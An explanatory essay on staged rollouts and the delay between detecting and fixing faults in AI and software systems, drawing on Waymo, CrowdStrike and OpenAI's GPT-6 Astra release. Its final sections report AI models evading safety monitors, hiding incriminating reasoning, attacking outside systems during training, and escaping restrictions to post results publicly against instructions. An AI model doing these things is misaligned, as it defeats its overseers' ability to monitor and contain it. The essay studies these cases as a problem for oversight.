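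Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total number of violations in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, so Waymo accounts for a very small share. The district's police say about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. This comparison is unfair to Waymo if it treats the fleet as one driver, because the fleet drives two million miles a week, as much as 8,000 people driving 250 miles each. But it does show that corrections work differently for Waymo. A citation changes one person's habits within days, while Waymo's cars keep driving the same way until engineers update the software, which can change every car.

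Waymo could have acted sooner by restricting its service. The school district asked it to stop operating while children were travelling on the buses, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents had caused a collision, and that it was confident its cars were safer around buses than human drivers. Pausing service during those hours would have cut the response lag for this fault almost to zero, but it would also have left other people without rides.

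In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo's repeated failures cast doubt on how it tests its quick fixes. He also asks how many other incidents have led to a quick fix without a recall or a news story. If there are many, the known cases are a biased sample, but the direction of the bias is unclear. The unknown cases would count in Waymo's favour if the fixes worked, but not if Waymo only thought they had.

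In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the school bus remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The period after the update was about a year, and that of the original fault only about two months, so the count alone does not show that the fix failed. To tell whether p had fallen, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in each period. It had asked for such figures in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would help it estimate q.

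The response lag will matter more as the fleet grows. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. If a similar fault appeared at the same rate per car and the update again took 18 days after the decision to reach every car, about five times as many violations would occur in those 18 days, even if someone noticed the first one immediately.

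## What staged rollouts limit and what they miss

In a *staged rollout*, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users or traffic first, then widens the release in steps if no problem appears. This weakens premise 3, that the instances act at the same time. If a service has hundreds of thousands of instances at work but only 1% of them run the new version, only those can produce its new faults, which limits the harm.

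### From first use to full release

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running large services, describes the standard method for staged rollouts. The part of the service that receives a change is called the *canary*, and the rest is the *control*. For a new language model, the process might go as follows.

1. Employees use the new version while the public stays on the old one.
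2. The developer sends a small share of public traffic, such as 1%, to the new version.
3. Software compares the canary with the control over the same hours.
4. If the canary does no worse, the developer widens the release, perhaps to 10% and then to everyone, and repeats the comparison each time.
5. If the canary does worse, the developer sends its traffic back to the old version.

During a staged rollout, the old version is still running, so switching users back to it can take minutes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o after a full release. Staging can therefore shorten the time it takes to respond to a fault, as well as limit the number of people affected.

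In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Engineers who watch only the total may mistake those errors for normal variation. Measuring each version separately shows that 20% of requests fail in the new one and very few in the old one. Google recommends relying on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, while the new version receives little traffic, and adding subtler measures as its share grows.

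A simultaneous control also makes it easier to tell a fault from normal variation in complaints, which Anthropic struggled to do in 2025. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, daily variation of 10% hid a rise of 8%. That variation affects the canary and the control alike, so the difference between them remains visible. Over 5 million canary requests, staff would expect about 5,000 complaints without the fault and 5,400 with it, and chance would typically change the count by only about 70.

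The canary must be large enough and last long enough to be representative. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a test at a quiet hour can miss them. Google advises that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, so one afternoon of results isn't enough to judge an agent whose tasks take two days. But a company that releases a new version every day can't test each one for a week without running several canaries at once. Google strongly advises against that because the canaries can distort each other's results.

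Google says that new software and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents, so staging could help with many of them. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. Failures of a navigation service, though, are probably easier to detect than bad advice from a chatbot.

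### Common, rare and intermediate failures

The following calculations use assumed inputs and do not come from a published study. Let f be the share of traffic that the new version receives (f no longer stands for the limit on regret). Staff still need k reports to recognise a problem, so k ÷ q failures occur before detection, as in a full release. They occur more slowly, however:

detection time = k ÷ (f × n × p × q)

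During the response lag, only the canary produces failures, so that part of the harm falls to the share f:

total harm = h × (k ÷ q + f × n × p × L)

The table assumes 100 million actions a day, a reporting rate of 1%, a threshold of five reports and a response lag of three days.

| Failure rate | Release | Detection time | Failures before detection | Failures during response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
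| 1 in 1,000 | Everyone at once | 7 minutes | 500 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% first | Half a day | 500 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | Everyone at once | 5 days | 500 | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 1% first | 500 days | 500 | 3 |

For the common failure, staging cuts the total from 300,500 to 3,500. For the rare one, the last row is unrealistic because no developer would wait 500 days. A three-day stage would produce about three failures and have a 3% chance of producing even one report. The developer would then widen the release, and about 800 failures would follow, as if there had been no stage. That total is small by comparison, but it could still be a disaster if each did great harm. Even if staff could see every failure, the rule of three implies that a stage of 3 million actions with no failures would only show that the rate was below about one in a million.

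Failures of intermediate frequency can do the most damage when a stage misses them. If one action in 10,000 fails, three days at 1% of traffic produce three reports on average, with an 18% chance of reaching the required five. If the developer then releases the version to everyone, the remaining reports arrive within an hour or so, but another 30,000 failures occur during the response lag. Adding a step at 10% of traffic would reveal the fault within half a day and limit failures during the lag to about 3,000. With three-day steps, the expected number of reports reaches five at a failure rate of one in 6,000 for the 1% step and one in 60,000 for the 10% step.

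Google's simpler model assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one, so staging reduces harm to a fraction f of what a full rollout would cause. That assumption is reasonable for a version that fails 20% of requests, because even a small canary then produces many errors within minutes. For rare failures, it makes staging look more effective than it is.

A developer can look for somewhat rarer failures before exposing anyone to them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response and has the new model write another. OpenAI used it to predict how often several GPT-5 models would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. OpenAI also says a retrospective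 test showed that the method would have revealed one new form of misbehaviour before release, in which a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It can still find much rarer behaviour than the three-day stage can, partly because software examines the responses instead of waiting for user reports. But it would also miss the one-in-a-million failure, and it depends on past conversations, which may not include the new uses people find for a more capable model.

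Staging can also prolong harm when the new version is a repair. Suppose a system takes 100 million actions a day, and a fault that affects one action in 1,000 has already reached everyone. If engineers give the repair to 1% of traffic for a day and 10% for another day before releasing it to everyone, the fault causes about 189,000 more failures than if they had released the repair to everyone at once. But skipping the stages risks spreading a faulty repair to everyone at once too. Rolling back to the old version largely avoids this choice, because that version has already served the public.

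### CrowdStrike's faulty update

In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software, Falcon. The fault was a programming error, not an incomplete objective, but the case illustrates the harm of releasing a change without a staged rollout.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It already released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the smaller configuration files, designed for rapid response, that help Falcon recognise new attacks.

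CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature that the company added in February. The feature's definition called for 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value for the 21st input. The four files that CrowdStrike released in March and April also accepted any value. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value. Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

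CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected about 8.5 million devices in that time, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for manual repairs. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again. Much of the harm therefore came after the 78-minute revision interval.

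If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it affected, and had taken the same 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged rollouts catch crashes easily because machines stop working soon after the update arrives. But the February software already contained the mismatch, and it passed through CrowdStrike's normal staged release because nothing triggered the fault at the time. A language model might likewise pass a staged release and then fail months later when a developer edits its system prompt, so each edit may need its own staged rollout.

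CrowdStrike now tests each configuration file on a small group of machines, then releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each step. SecurityWeek reports that a company vice president described this process to a US House subcommittee. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or lock a machine to one version of the files. But the machines updated last wait longer for protection against a new attack.

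### Blind spots and slow harms

Comparing a canary with a control reveals only the problems that the chosen metrics measure. A chatbot's flattering answer arrives on time and without an error message, so it passes every technical check. Measuring user approval doesn't reveal the problem either, because users liked the flattering GPT-4o.

Developers can test releases with measures that played no part in training. For example, doctors could grade a sample of medical answers without knowing which version wrote them. Developers can also let experts veto a release. Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. It also plans, in some cases, to run an extra test with volunteers who want to give direct feedback. It will be difficult to decide how much doubt should block a release, because a company that stopped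 every release over one tester's vague unease would also delay many good ones.

Some harms appear only after a rollout stage has ended. If bad dietary advice takes 30 days to make people ill, a three-day stage ends 27 days before the first illness. To detect such harms, a developer can keep a *long-term holdout group*, a random group of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. Suppose the group contains 1 million people and 1% of them fall ill within six months, compared with 1.1% of those on the new version. The new version's users then have 1,000 more illnesses per million people, whereas chance would typically change the count by about 100.

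A holdout group, which stays on the old version, can help detect a small effect that no individual could trace to the chatbot. But the developer has to find out who fell ill, which conversations seldom show, and by then most users have had the new version for six months. The holdout helps people recognise a slow harm but doesn't prevent the first cases. It also denies some users any improvements in the new version.

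### Effects that need many instances

In an earlier example, 400 coding agents sent a code library far more changes than its volunteers could review. In a 1% stage, only four agents would send a total of 12 changes a day, and the volunteers would review them all. The stage would go well because the harm depends on the number of agents, which staging keeps low.

Communication between instances can have a similar effect. In the model of shared discovery, a group of 1,000 instances is almost certain to find a given exploit within a week and pass it on. A 1% stage contains ten instances, which have only a 7% chance of finding it in that time.

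Even when a stage is large enough to cause such harm, comparing it with the control can hide the harm. If new agents flood the library with changes, the old agents' changes also wait longer for review, so both groups do equally badly. Google warns that a canary and its control can get worse together when they share systems, and recommends checking absolute standards as well as the difference between the two. Staff could set a limit on the total number of unreviewed changes to the library.

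One possible reply is that a developer could run a simulation with thousands of agents and a copy of the library. OpenAI's method doesn't yet do this, because it focuses on single responses. OpenAI has extended the method to agents that use tools. It took 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents and had another model imitate the tools' replies. With enough background information, the model produced imitations that an automatic judge could hardly distinguish from real records. A simulation of many agents would need realistic tools like these, but it would also need a realistic account of how the agents affect each other.

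Developers can also cap the number of instances that work on one shared state at once, and raise the cap in steps. A cap of 133 agents would keep the library within its volunteers' capacity. The cap works even if nobody recognises the danger, because it directly limits the number of actions. Capping is harder when several companies' agents use the same library, since each company can respect its own cap while the total exceeds what the volunteers can handle.

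### Early users and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted both access and features when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and software developers and ChatGPT's paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that some cybersecurity customers were among the first.

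Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. The company judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. So OpenAI is limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the release with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work on security flaws.

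Selecting early users in this way reduces the risk of misuse but makes them less representative. Staff at a security company are unlikely to ask Astra whether to stop taking heart medicine, so even a long trial there might reveal nothing about Astra's medical advice. A few days of limited access would also miss most rare or slow harms.

Random assignment makes the test group representative, since a random 1% of users should send nearly the same mixture of requests as the rest. The developer should assign users rather than individual requests. Otherwise, an answer from the new version may influence a question the user then sends to the old version, making the two harder to compare. But if the new version has a dangerous capability, random assignment would give some attackers early access to it. A developer could reserve that capability for vetted users and test everything else on a random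 sample of the public.

Customers can add their own stages to a rollout. OpenAI lets companies control which websites and desktop applications Astra may use, so a team can start with a few and add more. This limits the damage within each company, but a fault may still affect many companies at once if they expand access at a similar pace.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. Monitoring can raise the share of failures that are reported, which makes a small stage much more informative. In the calculation for a failure rate of one in a million, users reported 1% of failures, and the 1% stage needed 500 days to detect the problem. If a monitor flagged half of all failures, detection would take ten days, and ten failures would occur before then instead of 500.

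This improvement depends on how well the monitor detects the harmful actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out some kinds of sabotage in tests, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The tests were adversarial, and Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall, but the results are a reason not to assume that q is equally high for every kind of failure.

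### Before the public has access

Staging a public release cannot prevent harm during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers can address this by containing models from the start and widening access inside the company in steps too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack as a reason for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and network controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it.

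One of OpenAI's tests used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack, and gave the model chances to break into the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulated environment and concerns a form of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which an early stage, limited internal use, revealed a problem that tests had missed. The model could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging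 each action separately. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that a stage can reveal a fault before release, although it comes from the company's own account, which omits how long detection took and how many people were using the model. The users were employees, so the case does not show that a small public stage would work as well. OpenAI's launch documents for Astra date from the first days of its release, too early to show whether limited access revealed anything. Developers may also have little reason to publicise a fault they caught at 1% of traffic, so a lack of published cases is only weak evidence against staging.

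Limiting employees' access does not affect agents running in an evaluation, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Limited access also could not fully contain the long-running model. In one internal test, the model got past restrictions on its environment and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only within the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited the method.
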